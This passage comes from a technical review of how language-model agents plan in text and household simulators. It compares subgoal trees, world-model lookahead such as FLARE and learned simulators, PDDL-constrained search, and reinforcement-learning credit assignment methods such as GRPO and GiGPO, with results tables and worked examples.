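If the agent has to find wine, for instance, it can set up a fallback that searches the kitchen, then the living room, then the bedroom. Each copy of the model judges whether it has succeeded, and nothing outside the model checks this. A separate record tracks where any copy has seen movable objects.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on 100 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator with several rooms, and on ALFRED, the source of ALFWorld's tasks. In VirtualHome, Qwen 2.5 72B completed 61% of tasks with the tree and 31% with ReAct, which was given the same record of objects. In ALFRED's unseen rooms, the same model completed 39.8% with the tree and 39.1% with ReAct. Most ALFRED tasks take place in one room and have a single goal, so splitting them helps less.

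Removing only the option of parallel parts had no effect on the model's success rate in VirtualHome, but removing fallbacks as well lowered it from 61% to 46%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from a systematic search that continues when one room is empty. In the wine task, the wine was in the bedroom, but the ReAct agent never left the kitchen.

For each new subgoal, the program also showed the agents similar subgoals from successful training runs. Without these examples or the record of objects, the 72B model still did better with the tree than with ReAct (31% vs. 13%), but Qwen 2.5 7B did worse (2% vs. 7%). The smaller model seems to have needed relevant examples to imitate before it could split a task well.

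Choi and colleagues attribute only 4 of 39 failures by the 72B model with the full system to missing or incorrect subgoals. They attribute 13 to search, 12 to execution mistakes such as confusing objects, and 10 to ambiguous instructions.

### How often to make a new plan

These methods differ in how often they revise their plans. SGG-ReflAct never revises its plan, the State-Centric Decision Process does so only after repeated failures, and a ReAcTree agent can add subgoals whenever it chooses. A fixed plan can't account for what the agent discovers, but constant replanning is slow and may lead the agent to abandon a good plan halfway.

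Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) describe this as a trade-off in *Learning When to Plan*. An agent should make a new plan only if the expected gain is greater than the cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{new plan}}] - V_{\text{current plan}} > C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

Here $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from now on. The costs are the computation, the delay, and the instability from changing plans too often. An agent can't calculate these values exactly, so the researchers trained it to decide when planning was worthwhile.

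One study tested how often agents should plan, using a search task on a partly hidden graph and Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. On long tasks, agents that planned before every action did worse than agents that planned less often, but never planning also limited performance. The researchers first trained a model on examples with plans at varying intervals, then used reinforcement learning in Crafter. The resulting agents learned from fewer attempts and reached more complex goals. Neither environment is a household or science lab, and the best interval between plans probably depends on how often the agent learns something that should change its plan.

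### A supplied plan or an ability to plan

Higher success with subgoals is evidence of planning only if the agent worked out the subgoals itself. In ALFWorld, SGG-ReflAct's prompts largely supply them. The planner's instructions give the required order, which is to obtain an object, then heat, clean or cool it, then place it. The agent's prompt also contains a solved example for each of the six task types, with the subgoals listed in order. These lists closely resemble the script that Shridhar and colleagues wrote to produce ALFWorld's demonstrations. An agent can therefore succeed with little planning, though it still has to search the room and keep track of its progress.

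ReflAct gives the model less help, since its instruction doesn't mention specific steps, though its prompt includes a solved example. The State-Centric Decision Process has no solved examples, so GPT-4 had to choose the conditions and their order from general instructions. This method's ScienceWorld score is therefore better evidence that a model can break down a task, although the extra information about progress makes the score hard to compare with others.

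An agent's response to an incomplete plan is more informative than its ability to follow a complete one. Llama could sometimes supply a missing step, but not reliably. The plan for boiling mercury didn't name a heat source, but Llama wrote that it should use heat, noticed the blast furnace and eventually succeeded. With caesium, it reached a furnace but didn't use it.

Researchers could test this ability directly by deleting a step from a correct plan and checking whether the agent restores it. They could also insert a wrong step, such as cooling an object that the goal requires to be hot. An agent that follows the plan anyway is relying on the plan's text, while one that notices the conflict must have compared the step with the goal.

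Another approach is to compare an agent's own plans with better plans supplied to it. Paglieri and colleagues found that their trained agents achieved more in Crafter with human-written plans than on their own. The agents could carry out plans they hadn't come up with, so their success with a supplied plan overstated how well they could plan.

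## Looking ahead with a model of the environment

An agent without a supplied plan can still work out where its commands would lead. For this it needs a world model, a component that predicts the next observation or state from the present one and a command. The agent can then test commands in the world model before it uses one in the real environment:

1. It proposes a few commands.
2. It predicts what each command would do, and often what a few further commands would do after that.
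3. It gives each predicted future a value.
4. It carries out the first command of the best future and drops the rest.
5. It reads the real result and starts again.

Replanning after every command limits the damage from a bad prediction, because the agent corrects its picture of the room each time. It also takes a lot of compute, since the agent repeats the whole calculation at every step.

### Cooling a mug

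*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as simulators, lists everything in an ALFWorld kitchen. (A different Li and colleagues developed GiG.) The task is to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. One mug is on the countertop, one is on a cabinet and one is inside a closed cabinet.

Suppose the agent has just picked up the mug from the countertop. With a mug in hand and a coffee machine in the goal, `go to coffeemachine 1` is a tempting next command. An agent that looks three commands ahead could compare two futures:

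| Commands | Predicted situation | Commands still needed |
|---|---|---|
| `go to coffeemachine 1`, `put mug 2 in/on coffeemachine 1`, `take mug 2 from coffeemachine 1` | uncooled mug in hand, at the coffee machine | 4 |
| `go to fridge 1`, `cool mug 2 with fridge 1`, `go to coffeemachine 1` | cold mug in hand, at the coffee machine | 1 |

Neither future reaches the goal within three commands, so ALFWorld's single reward can't show which is better. The agent also has to judge that a cold mug at the coffee machine is closer to the goal than an uncooled one. If it does, it goes to the fridge and finishes in four commands instead of seven.

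### How FLARE chooses a command

FLARE is the method that Wang, Wu and colleagues developed alongside their proofs about greedy choice. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends a limited number of simulations mostly on the options that have looked best so far. With the default settings, it chooses a command as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight commands for the current state.
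2. Each simulation starts from the current state and follows the commands with the highest selection scores.
3. When a simulation reaches a new state, the model proposes up to eight commands there as well. No simulation goes deeper than three commands.
4. The model scores the simulated path as a whole by comparing it with other paths. If FLARE has already scored a very similar path, it reuses that score.
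5. Each command on the path takes on the average score of all the simulated paths that include it. This average is its value, $Q$.
6. After 16 simulations, the agent carries out the command with the highest $Q$, then begins a new search from the state it reaches.

In step 2, the selection score of a command $a$ is its value $Q_a$ plus a bonus:

$$\text{score}_a = Q_a + 1.4\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a + 1}}.$$

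Here $n$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the state, and $n_a$ is the number that tried this command there. As in the button task, the second term favors options that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose ten simulations in the mug example have produced these made-up scores:

| Command | Simulations | $Q$ | Second term | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `go to fridge 1` | 5 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.57 |
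| `go to coffeemachine 1` | 3 | 0.4 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| `go to cabinet 3` | 2 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.33 |

The agent simulates going to the fridge twice more. If the averages stay the same, it then simulates going to the coffee machine, whose selection score is by then slightly higher (1.50 to 1.48). When it acts, the agent still goes to the fridge, because its real choice depends only on $Q$.

In the published pseudocode, each of FLARE's sixteen simulations stops as soon as it reaches a state that the search hasn't expanded. The first test of any command therefore looks only one step ahead, and FLARE searches three steps ahead only along paths that it has already started to explore.

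Step 4 also brings back some of the problem that FLARE is supposed to solve. In theory, the value of a path is the sum of its rewards, but in practice a language model judges which path looks better. Judging a situation up to three commands away should be easier than judging the first command alone, but a model that rated any mug near a coffee machine highly could still favor the wrong path.

### FLARE's results

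The main tests use the knowledge-graph questions on which Wang, Wu and colleagues measured myopic traps. The result of following each link is known, so FLARE doesn't have to predict it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four language models and two agent frameworks.

| Question set | Greedy | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 71.8 |
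| WebQSP | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 89.9 |
| GrailQA | 76.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 87.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with greedy choice in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.1 points in the other. FLARE entered a trap at the first step in 17.8% of cases and recovered from 29.7% of its errors, doing better than two-step lookahead on both measures. Its remaining failures were more often loops or stopping too early.

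In the ALFWorld comparison, GPT-4o mini completed 61.3% of tasks with ReAct, 73.5% with a tree search that committed to a whole plan, and 77.8% with FLARE, which replans after every command. The gain over ReAct is too large to be luck. Chance could easily explain the difference of about nine tasks between the two kinds of search, so these results are weak evidence for replanning after every command.

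The paper doesn't explain how FLARE predicted the results of commands in ALFWorld. Gao and colleagues, for instance, ran each candidate command in a copy of the game. If FLARE's search did the same for several steps, it could reveal what was in a closed fridge before the agent opened it, and some of its success would come from information that an ordinary agent doesn't have.

### A language model as the simulator

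An agent without a copy of the game could use a language model to predict what would happen. Li, Wang and colleagues tested how well this works. They collected 40,000 GPT-4o transcripts from each of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, including failed attempts, and trained small models to predict the environment's next reply. They counted a prediction as correct only if the reply and the success signal both matched exactly.

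| Simulator | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9% | 98.6% |

Training on the environment helps a lot, although the larger models are now several generations old. Small differences in accuracy matter because errors accumulate. If errors were independent, Claude with three examples would predict three ALFWorld replies in a row correctly only 46% of the time ($0.770^3$), and even the trained model would predict 42 ScienceWorld steps without an error only 55% of the time ($0.986^{42}$).

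Many of those errors may be harmless differences in wording. A better test is whether commands that work in the simulator also work in the real environment. The researchers had seven agents attempt tasks inside the trained Qwen simulator, then replayed the same commands in the real environment without letting the agents adjust them.

| Average success rate | Real environment | Simulator | Replay in real environment |
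|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

In ALFWorld, replaying commands from simulated attempts in the real environment succeeded almost as often as acting there from the start, even in rooms that the simulator hadn't seen in training. WebShop was harder because the simulator had to generate search results. When GPT-4o's simulated attempts began with real search results, its replays succeeded nearly as often as its ordinary attempts.

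The averages hide errors in both directions, though. GPT-4-turbo completed 50.0% of its ScienceWorld tasks in the simulator but only 36.6% in the replay, so the simulator had counted many failed attempts as successes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error went the other way, with 45.6% in the simulator and 58.0% in the replay. A planner that relied on this simulator would sometimes choose bad plans and reject good ones.

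Simulators are also less reliable when an agent behaves differently from the one that produced the training data. When a simulator was trained only on 4,000 GPT-4o transcripts, GPT-4o mini's replays in ScienceWorld succeeded about half as often as its real attempts. Training on transcripts from four different agents raised this ratio to about four fifths, but made replays less successful for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

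### What the simulator already knows

The ALFWorld simulator had a large advantage over any agent that has to search a kitchen, because its prompt listed the contents of every receptacle, including the closed ones. It could predict, for example, that opening cabinet 3 would reveal a mug. Its 99.9% accuracy shows that a small model can learn the rules of ALFWorld and keep track of changes, but not that it can guess where unseen objects are.

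An agent that doesn't know what is in a cabinet has to consider more than one result. If it believes that the cabinet contains a mug with probability $p$, the value of opening it is

$$V(\text{open}) = p\,V(\text{mug found}) + (1-p)\,V(\text{no mug}).$$

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing its task if it finds a mug and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Opening a cabinet with a 30% chance of containing a mug then gives it a 62% chance of completing the task, compared with 52% for a drawer with a 5% chance of containing one. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* describes a component that tracks probabilities like these. A simulator that generates one definite result per run would need many runs to represent them.

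Li, Wang and colleagues used their simulator to check actions in advance only in WebShop, where buying a product ends the attempt. The agent simulated each purchase first and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With at most two checks per attempt, all seven agents improved, by 1 to 15.6 percentage points. Allowing more checks didn't always help. GPT-4-turbo completed 17.7% of tasks without checks, 33.3% with a limit of two and 25.6% with a limit of 50.

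The same kind of check would suit ScienceWorld's `focus on` command, since a wrong choice can end the attempt. However, the trained simulator's prompt listed the goals, including which object to focus on. An agent without that list would still have to work out the right object from the task.

### A wrong prediction that repeats itself

The mug task also shows how lookahead can cause a failure. The agent is again at the countertop with the mug in hand, but this time its world model wrongly predicts that it can cool the mug from there. Its best future is now:

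1. `cool mug 2 with fridge 1`
2. `go to coffeemachine 1`
3. `put mug 2 in/on coffeemachine 1`

The agent's plan appears to reach the goal in three commands, but the correct plan takes four. When the agent tries to cool the mug, the simulator returns "Nothing happens" and the room stays the same. If the world model also stays the same, the agent will choose the same command again and repeat it until it runs out of steps.

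An agent that went to the fridge out of habit would have done better. Replanning can correct a mistaken belief about where the mug is, because the next observation contradicts it. It can correct a mistaken rule only if the agent also uses the failed command to change that rule.

### Rules learned from experience

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2025) describes an agent that makes this kind of correction without further training of the language model. The agent compares its world model's predictions with what happened. A language model then extracts three kinds of knowledge from the transcripts: rules about when actions fail, a graph of what each action or product requires, and a graph of where the agent has seen objects.

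The language model turns this knowledge into short Python functions. Each function takes an observation and a command, and returns whether the command should work, with an explanation and a suggestion. In the mug example, a function could return "false" for any attempt to cool an object when no fridge is nearby. To keep the collection small, the program favors the functions that together correct the most wrong predictions.

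Before each real action, the agent proposes a command and the language model predicts whether it will succeed. If a learned function gives a different prediction, the agent uses that one instead. If the command is predicted to fail, the agent reads the explanation and proposes another, until a command passes or the agent reaches its retry limit.

This agent completed 98% of ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks after four rounds of learning. The best earlier methods in the comparison completed 95%, or about four fewer tasks. ReAct completed 74%, but it didn't have several rounds of experience to learn from, so the gap between it and this agent doesn't measure the effect of lookahead alone.

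A more direct measure comes from Mars, a survival game whose rules can differ from common sense. Zhou and colleagues collected transitions that the language model had predicted incorrectly. Over the rounds of learning, the share of these transitions that the learned knowledge corrected rose from 0% to 92.3%, and the agent's average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7.

The world model in *WALL-E 2.0* is much simpler than the simulators above because it predicts only whether a command will work. Putting an uncooled mug in the coffee machine would pass its check, as would focusing on water in ScienceWorld, unless the agent had learned a separate rule against it. The published procedure also accepts the first command that passes instead of comparing several futures. The language model must therefore still identify which valid commands lead to the goal.

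### Rules supplied in advance

An agent doesn't have to learn the rules of its environment if someone writes them down. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) supply the rules in PDDL. They tested their agent in visual simulators, on 200 VirtualHome tasks and ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks, so its results are not comparable with those from text games.

The agent works in two phases. First, a model that can read images explores the room to find the objects the task requires. A separate program offers the model a list of places to inspect and records what the model finds. The program accepts a claim about an object's location only if several views or a successful interaction support it. This phase ends with a list of facts about the room.

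In the second phase, the agent plans from those facts without looking at the room again. A program uses the PDDL rules to work out which actions are possible in each state and what each would change. While the language model writes a command, the program blocks every token that couldn't lead to a possible action. The model could not write a command to cool the mug from the countertop, because the preconditions wouldn't hold, but it could still write one that puts the uncooled mug in the coffee machine.

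Tree search deals with this second problem. The language model's probabilities suggest which commands to try first, and a program evaluates each resulting plan $\pi$:

$$V(\pi) = \begin{cases} R_G & \text{if the plan reaches the goal,} \\ -h(s_\pi,G) - \lambda|\pi| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_G$ is a positive reward, $h$ estimates the distance from the plan's final state $s_\pi$ to the goal $G$, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty for the plan's length $|\pi|$. The estimate comes from standard formulas in classical planning. In FLARE, a language model judges an unfinished path, whereas this agent can calculate that the mug still needs cooling.

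The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that each of three sizes of Qwen3.5 completed. Every version except the first uses the facts collected in the exploration phase to plan.

| Method | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control from images | 1.5 | 6.0 | 26.9 |
| Plan without thinking | 2.4 | 10.0 | 15.4 |
| Plan after thinking | 5.6 | 10.8 | 16.9 |
| Rules only | 24.0 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
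| Search only | 4.8 | 22.3 | 29.2 |
| Rules and search | 90.3 | 97.8 | 95.5 |

The rules keep the agent from choosing impossible actions, and the search keeps it from choosing possible but useless ones. The agent needed both in ALFWorld. In VirtualHome, where plans were shorter, the 27B model completed 98.5% of tasks with rules alone, 99% with search alone, and 99% with both.

(The ALFWorld percentages for the partial versions that plan from collected facts fit 125 or 130 tasks better than 134. A few tasks may be missing from those rows, but far too few to change the result.)

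These models had to write the whole plan at once and received no feedback while carrying it out, so their low scores for planning after thinking don't show that they can plan only 17% of household tasks. A model that could recover from a rejected command might have done considerably better.

### What is left for the language model

With the rules and search in place, the model mainly chooses where to look and identifies what it finds. A program obtains the formal goal from the benchmark's own annotation, so the model doesn't have to interpret the English instruction. During planning, the model suggests which allowed commands to try first.

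That last contribution may not be necessary. Once the facts, rules and goal are available, a classical planner such as Fast Downward could search for a plan without a language model. Albinhassan and colleagues use formulas from that planner to guide their search, but they don't compare their agent with the planner. Their experiment shows that the combined system plans well, but not how much of the planning the language model does.

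Most of the remaining failures happened before planning began. Averaged over the three models, 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because the agent didn't collect the right facts, and only 1% failed during the search. Small objects, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop, were a particular problem.

Such an error is hard to repair because the agent carries out its plan without checking the room again. If it recorded the wrong cabinet for a mug, the plan would fail when the agent tried to pick up the mug, even though every step followed the rules. An agent that replanned after each command could go back to searching.

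### The price of looking ahead

FLARE may need up to 16 rounds of proposing, predicting and scoring before it issues a single command, whereas ReAct normally needs one call to the model. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per knowledge-graph question on average. It needed 61,000 to reach similar accuracy without a limit on the number of proposed actions, and it used 34,000 without stored path scores. The researchers give no matching figures for ALFWorld.

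Lookahead can also save computation if it replaces long reasoning or repeated observations. Albinhassan and colleagues averaged token and image counts over their two simulators at each model size. At best, their full method generated a quarter as many tokens as thinking and two thirds as many as search without rules. It typically needed four to six images per task, compared with 13 to 34 for direct control. The token counts exclude the classical planning calculations, and the search could take up to 250 seconds per task.

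Learning a world model also requires data up front. The simulators that Li, Wang and colleagues trained for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld leveled off in accuracy at about 20,000 transcripts, though a model with 1.5 billion parameters was large enough to learn most of the rules. In Mars, Zhou and colleagues needed only 5,600 steps of experience. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method that trains its own world model, earned a higher average reward (7.9 vs. 6.7) but used a million steps.

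## What reinforcement learning adds

An agent that looks ahead does extra computation before every command. Reinforcement learning moves most of that computation into a training phase, where the agent attempts many tasks and a program adjusts the model to make commands from successful attempts more probable. The trained agent can then follow a heuristic policy, choosing commands without simulating their results, because the score it gives each command already reflects long-run value. High task performance after training is therefore weak evidence of planning.

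### A round of training

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, describe a setup that several later studies share. On ALFWorld, each round of training works like this:

1. The program picks 16 tasks and starts eight identical copies of each.
2. The agent attempts all 128, with up to 50 steps per attempt. It has to write a thought between "think" tags before every command.
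3. Each attempt earns 10 for success or 0 for failure, minus 0.1 for every invalid command.
4. The program compares the eight attempts at each task and gives every response an advantage, a number that is positive if the response did better than its peers and negative if it did worse.
5. It adjusts the model to make responses with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original version.

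Feng and colleagues ran 150 rounds, a total of 19,200 attempts. Their prompt lists the admissible commands but includes only the agent's last two observations and commands, so an agent that looked in a cabinet ten steps ago has no record of it.

The reward doesn't depend on the content of the thought. A thought and the command after it form one response and share one advantage, so if an agent writes something false about an apple and then heats the apple correctly, training makes both the false thought and the correct command more probable.

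The simplest way to calculate advantages is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers first used for single-answer problems such as mathematics. If attempt $\tau_i$ earns a total reward of $R(\tau_i)$, and there are $N$ attempts at the task, its advantage is

$$A^E(\tau_i) = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \text{mean}\{R(\tau_1),\ldots,R(\tau_N)\}}{F_{\text{norm}}},$$

where $F_{\text{norm}}$ is usually the standard deviation of the same rewards. Four attempts with rewards of 10, 10, 0 and 0 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1.

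Every response in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a wasted trip to an empty drawer in the first attempt gets the same 1 as the command that heats the apple, and a sensible search in the third attempt gets −1.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, but one includes an invalid command and earns 9.9. By this formula its advantage is −2.6, which is further below zero than the advantage of the failed attempts in the example above. Feng and colleagues also tested $F_{\text{norm}} = 1$, which would make the advantage about −0.09.

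### Comparing commands from the same state

GiGPO, the method that Feng and colleagues introduced, makes use of the fact that different attempts at a task often pass through the same state. For each such state, the program collects all the commands that the agent issued there and compares their discounted returns,

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward loses 5% of its value for every step of delay. The advantage of a command $a_t$ within the group $G^S(s)$, which holds everything the agent did in state $s$, is

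$$A^S(a_t) = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}\{R : R \in G^S(s)\}}{F_{\text{norm}}},$$

and the total advantage is $A = A^E + \omega A^S$, with $\omega = 1$.

In the example with four attempts, suppose the agent picks up the apple at the dining table in both successful attempts. In the first, it then goes straight to the microwave and reaches the goal with its fourth command. In the second, it looks in a cabinet before going to the microwave and needs ten commands.

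| | `go to microwave 1` | `go to cabinet 4` |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the whole attempt, $A^E$ | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted return, $R_t$ | 8.57 | 6.30 |
| Advantage within the shared state, $A^S$ | 1 | −1 |
| Total advantage, $A$ | 2 | 0 |

GRPO would reinforce both commands equally, while GiGPO reinforces only the trip to the microwave. If the detour had come from one of the failed attempts, its total would be −2.

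The comparison requires at least two attempts that took different actions in the same state. In a sample run from Feng and colleagues, the trained agent opens the microwave before heating an egg, which ALFWorld doesn't require. If the agent opens the door in all eight attempts at a task, the comparison can't show that the step is unnecessary.

It can also mislead when two situations look the same but aren't. An agent standing at a countertop with nothing in its hands may be at the start of a two-object task, or it may have already delivered the first object. The second situation is more likely to end in success whatever the agent does next, so its next command gets credit for earlier progress. Several methods from 2026 address this and related problems:

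- ProGPO, by Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compares commands only if the preceding observations match too. This is fairer, but it leaves 44.5% of ALFWorld steps without a usable comparison. ProGPO therefore also credits each command with the change in value, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is estimated from the average return of steps in similar situations.
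- G2PO, by Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, merges all attempts at a task into one graph, with states as points and commands as links. It compares changes in value across the whole graph, so a breakthrough counts for more than a slightly better choice in an unimportant state. The gain over GRPO on ALFWorld is up to 22.2 percentage points.
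- MCGPO, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, compares commands only if the state looks the same and the agent has made the same progress on the task. Four of the eight attempts supply a pair of commands, and the other four supply the evidence about which command led to success more often.
- SCALE, by Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, trains a critic to predict the chance of success after each step and credits a command for raising it. An ordinary critic, which predicts future reward, ranked alternative commands little better than chance when the end of the attempt was far away.

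### Scores, training runs and task types

The table gives ALFWorld success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5. PPO is an older method that uses an ordinary critic, and GraphGPO is the method that MCGPO extends.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| ProGPO | 90.1% | not tested |
| GraphGPO | 92.60% | 94.84% |
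| MCGPO | 93.65% | 96.30% |
| SCALE | 93.4% | 97.4% |

With the 7B model, GiGPO leads GRPO by 13.2 points. Feng and colleagues trained three times with each method, and the standard deviation was 1.3 points for GiGPO and 5.2 for GRPO, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck. MCGPO's lead over GraphGPO is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues also used three training runs, but the differences of 1.04 and 1.46 points amount to one or two of the 128 test tasks. Fan and Liu report a lead of 2.3 points over the best method they reran under the same conditions, with three validation seeds for each.

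Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained for 250 rounds instead of 150, and they took GiGPO's score from the original paper. The starting model also matters a great deal. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports success rates of 77.6%, 91.4% and 97.7% after the same GRPO training from three starting checkpoints. The lowest result matches Feng and colleagues' 7B score on every task type. Better preparation before reinforcement learning therefore improved the final score by more than GiGPO did.

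Averages also hide large differences between task types, shown here for the 7B model.

| Task type | Untrained | GRPO | GiGPO | MCGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 33.4% | 90.8% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Examine in light | 21.6% | 66.1% | 82.7% | 98.6% |
| Clean and place | 19.3% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Heat and place | 6.9% | 74.7% | 83.7% | 93.1% |
| Cool and place | 2.8% | 72.5% | 89.3% | 94.0% |
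| Pick two and place | 3.2% | 64.7% | 79.2% | 92.3% |

The gap between the best and worst task types shrinks from 26 points with GRPO to 20 with GiGPO and under 8 with MCGPO. The number of training tasks doesn't explain which types are hard. GRPO did worst on examining objects in light, which has the fewest training tasks in ALFWorld, and placing two objects, which has the most.

ScienceWorld remains much harder than ALFWorld. Liu, Kai and colleagues report that the 7B model completed 49.1% of ScienceWorld tasks after GRPO, 53.4% after GiGPO and 66.5% after SCALE. GiGPO's advantage over GRPO is only about a third as large as in ALFWorld. This may be because substances warm up and plants grow by themselves, so identical states recur less often and GiGPO has fewer commands to compare.

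### Routines, search and memory

Feng and colleagues' records of training a 1.5B model are consistent with the agent learning one routine for each of ALFWorld's six task types. The agent attempted each task eight times, and visits to matching states were grouped together. Early in training, more than 20% of these groups contained at least ten visits, a sign of loops and rejected commands. By round 140, most groups contained six to eight, which suggests that nearly every attempt passed through the same states once. A good planner would also behave consistently, though, so we can't tell from this pattern whether the agent was planning or following routines.

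Leaving some task types out of training is a better test. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO but held out ALFWorld's cooling and two-object tasks, along with one task type from each ScienceWorld topic.

| Model | ALFWorld, trained types | ALFWorld, held-back types | ScienceWorld, trained types | ScienceWorld, held-back types |
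|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 44% | 46% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95% | 86% | 57% | 40% |

The smaller model lost about half its success rate in both environments, as expected if it had mainly learned routines. The larger model lost much less in ALFWorld, where it could adapt what it had learned because cooling an object is much like heating it. Some of its 86% success rate may also come from abilities it had before training.

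Training can also improve search, as it did in Schmied and colleagues' button task, but GiGPO agents still search badly. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, retrained a 1.5B agent with GiGPO and found that 45% of its steps repeated an earlier command or observation from the same attempt. Its failed attempts consisted mostly of such repetition. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) likewise found that GRPO training did not make agents less prone to repeat actions overall. A prompt that shows only two past steps probably makes the repetition worse, because the agent can't see where it has already searched.

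Dupty and colleagues penalized the agent by one fortieth of the reward for success whenever an observation had already appeared in the attempt. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every failed command, so the agent also received the penalty for every failure after the first. They trained two agents that differed only in whether they received this penalty, using PPO for 100 rounds, and tested both on 128 tasks in unseen rooms.

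| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different places visited per attempt | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Attempts in which the agent finds the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Commands whose preconditions hold | 67.8% | 81.9% |
| Valid command right after an invalid one | 50.8% | 64.2% |

The penalty removed a major obstacle by improving search, since an agent can't complete a task without finding the object. It also reduced invalid commands.

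After 300 rounds of training, the agent with the penalty completed 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks in unseen rooms, compared with 82.8% for the retrained GiGPO agent. In seen rooms, the scores were 95.3% and 89.1%. By then, both agents satisfied the preconditions of nearly all their commands. The GiGPO agent's remaining weakness was repeating itself when it searched a room.

Trained agents can also misread their observations. *AHEAD* (2026) describes a GRPO-trained agent told to put a hot plate in a cabinet. It repeatedly overlooks plates that the simulator has listed, circles between the same countertops and empty cabinets, and reaches the 50-step limit without picking anything up. A longer memory might have stopped the circling, but the agent would still have needed to notice the plates.

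### What happens to the thoughts

Since the reward ignores what a thought says, training could turn thoughts into empty formulas. *RAGEN* (2025) reported an early case of this, in which agents began with varied reasoning about a simple choice task and ended with repetitive responses. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, then looked for the same problem in puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and other tasks. They split the variety of an agent's thoughts into two parts,

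$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X),$$

where $X$ is everything the agent has read and $Z$ is its thought. $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the thoughts vary when the agent faces the same situation repeatedly. $I(X;Z)$ measures how much they depend on the situation. An agent that finds a hundred ways to write "I should consider my options" has a high $H(Z \mid X)$ and an $I(X;Z)$ near zero. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse. Researchers who monitor only the first quantity will miss it.

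To detect it, they calculated how probable each thought would have been after every prompt in the batch. The prompt that produced a thought should usually give it the highest probability if thoughts fit their situations, but no more often than chance if they are templates. In training, the share of thoughts that passed this test fell before the success rate did, while the thoughts stayed varied. Thoughts also became shorter in all eight environments where the researchers measured their length. Shorter thoughts are not necessarily worse, because agents can learn to skip thoughts they don't need.

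Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks on which every attempt earns the same reward. The advantages are then all zero, so the model is influenced only by terms that don't depend on the task, such as the penalty for drifting from its original version. In one experiment, they sorted tasks into quarters by how much the rewards varied and trained a separate agent on each. With each step down in variation, the agents succeeded less and their thoughts were less closely linked to their situations. Skipping tasks with little variation in reward raised a 3B model's success rate in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%, but made little or no difference in some other tasks.

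The same conditions arise late in ALFWorld training. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each task, all eight attempts succeed on 66% of tasks ($0.95^8$). But Wang, Gui and colleagues didn't test ALFWorld, and another study, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), found changes there that don't look like collapse. Models trained with a GRPO-type method looped less in their reasoning and more often considered several commands or replaced one they had proposed. This happened even when the researchers had trained them on incorrect predictions of the simulator's replies, so more deliberate-looking thoughts don't imply a better understanding of the environment.

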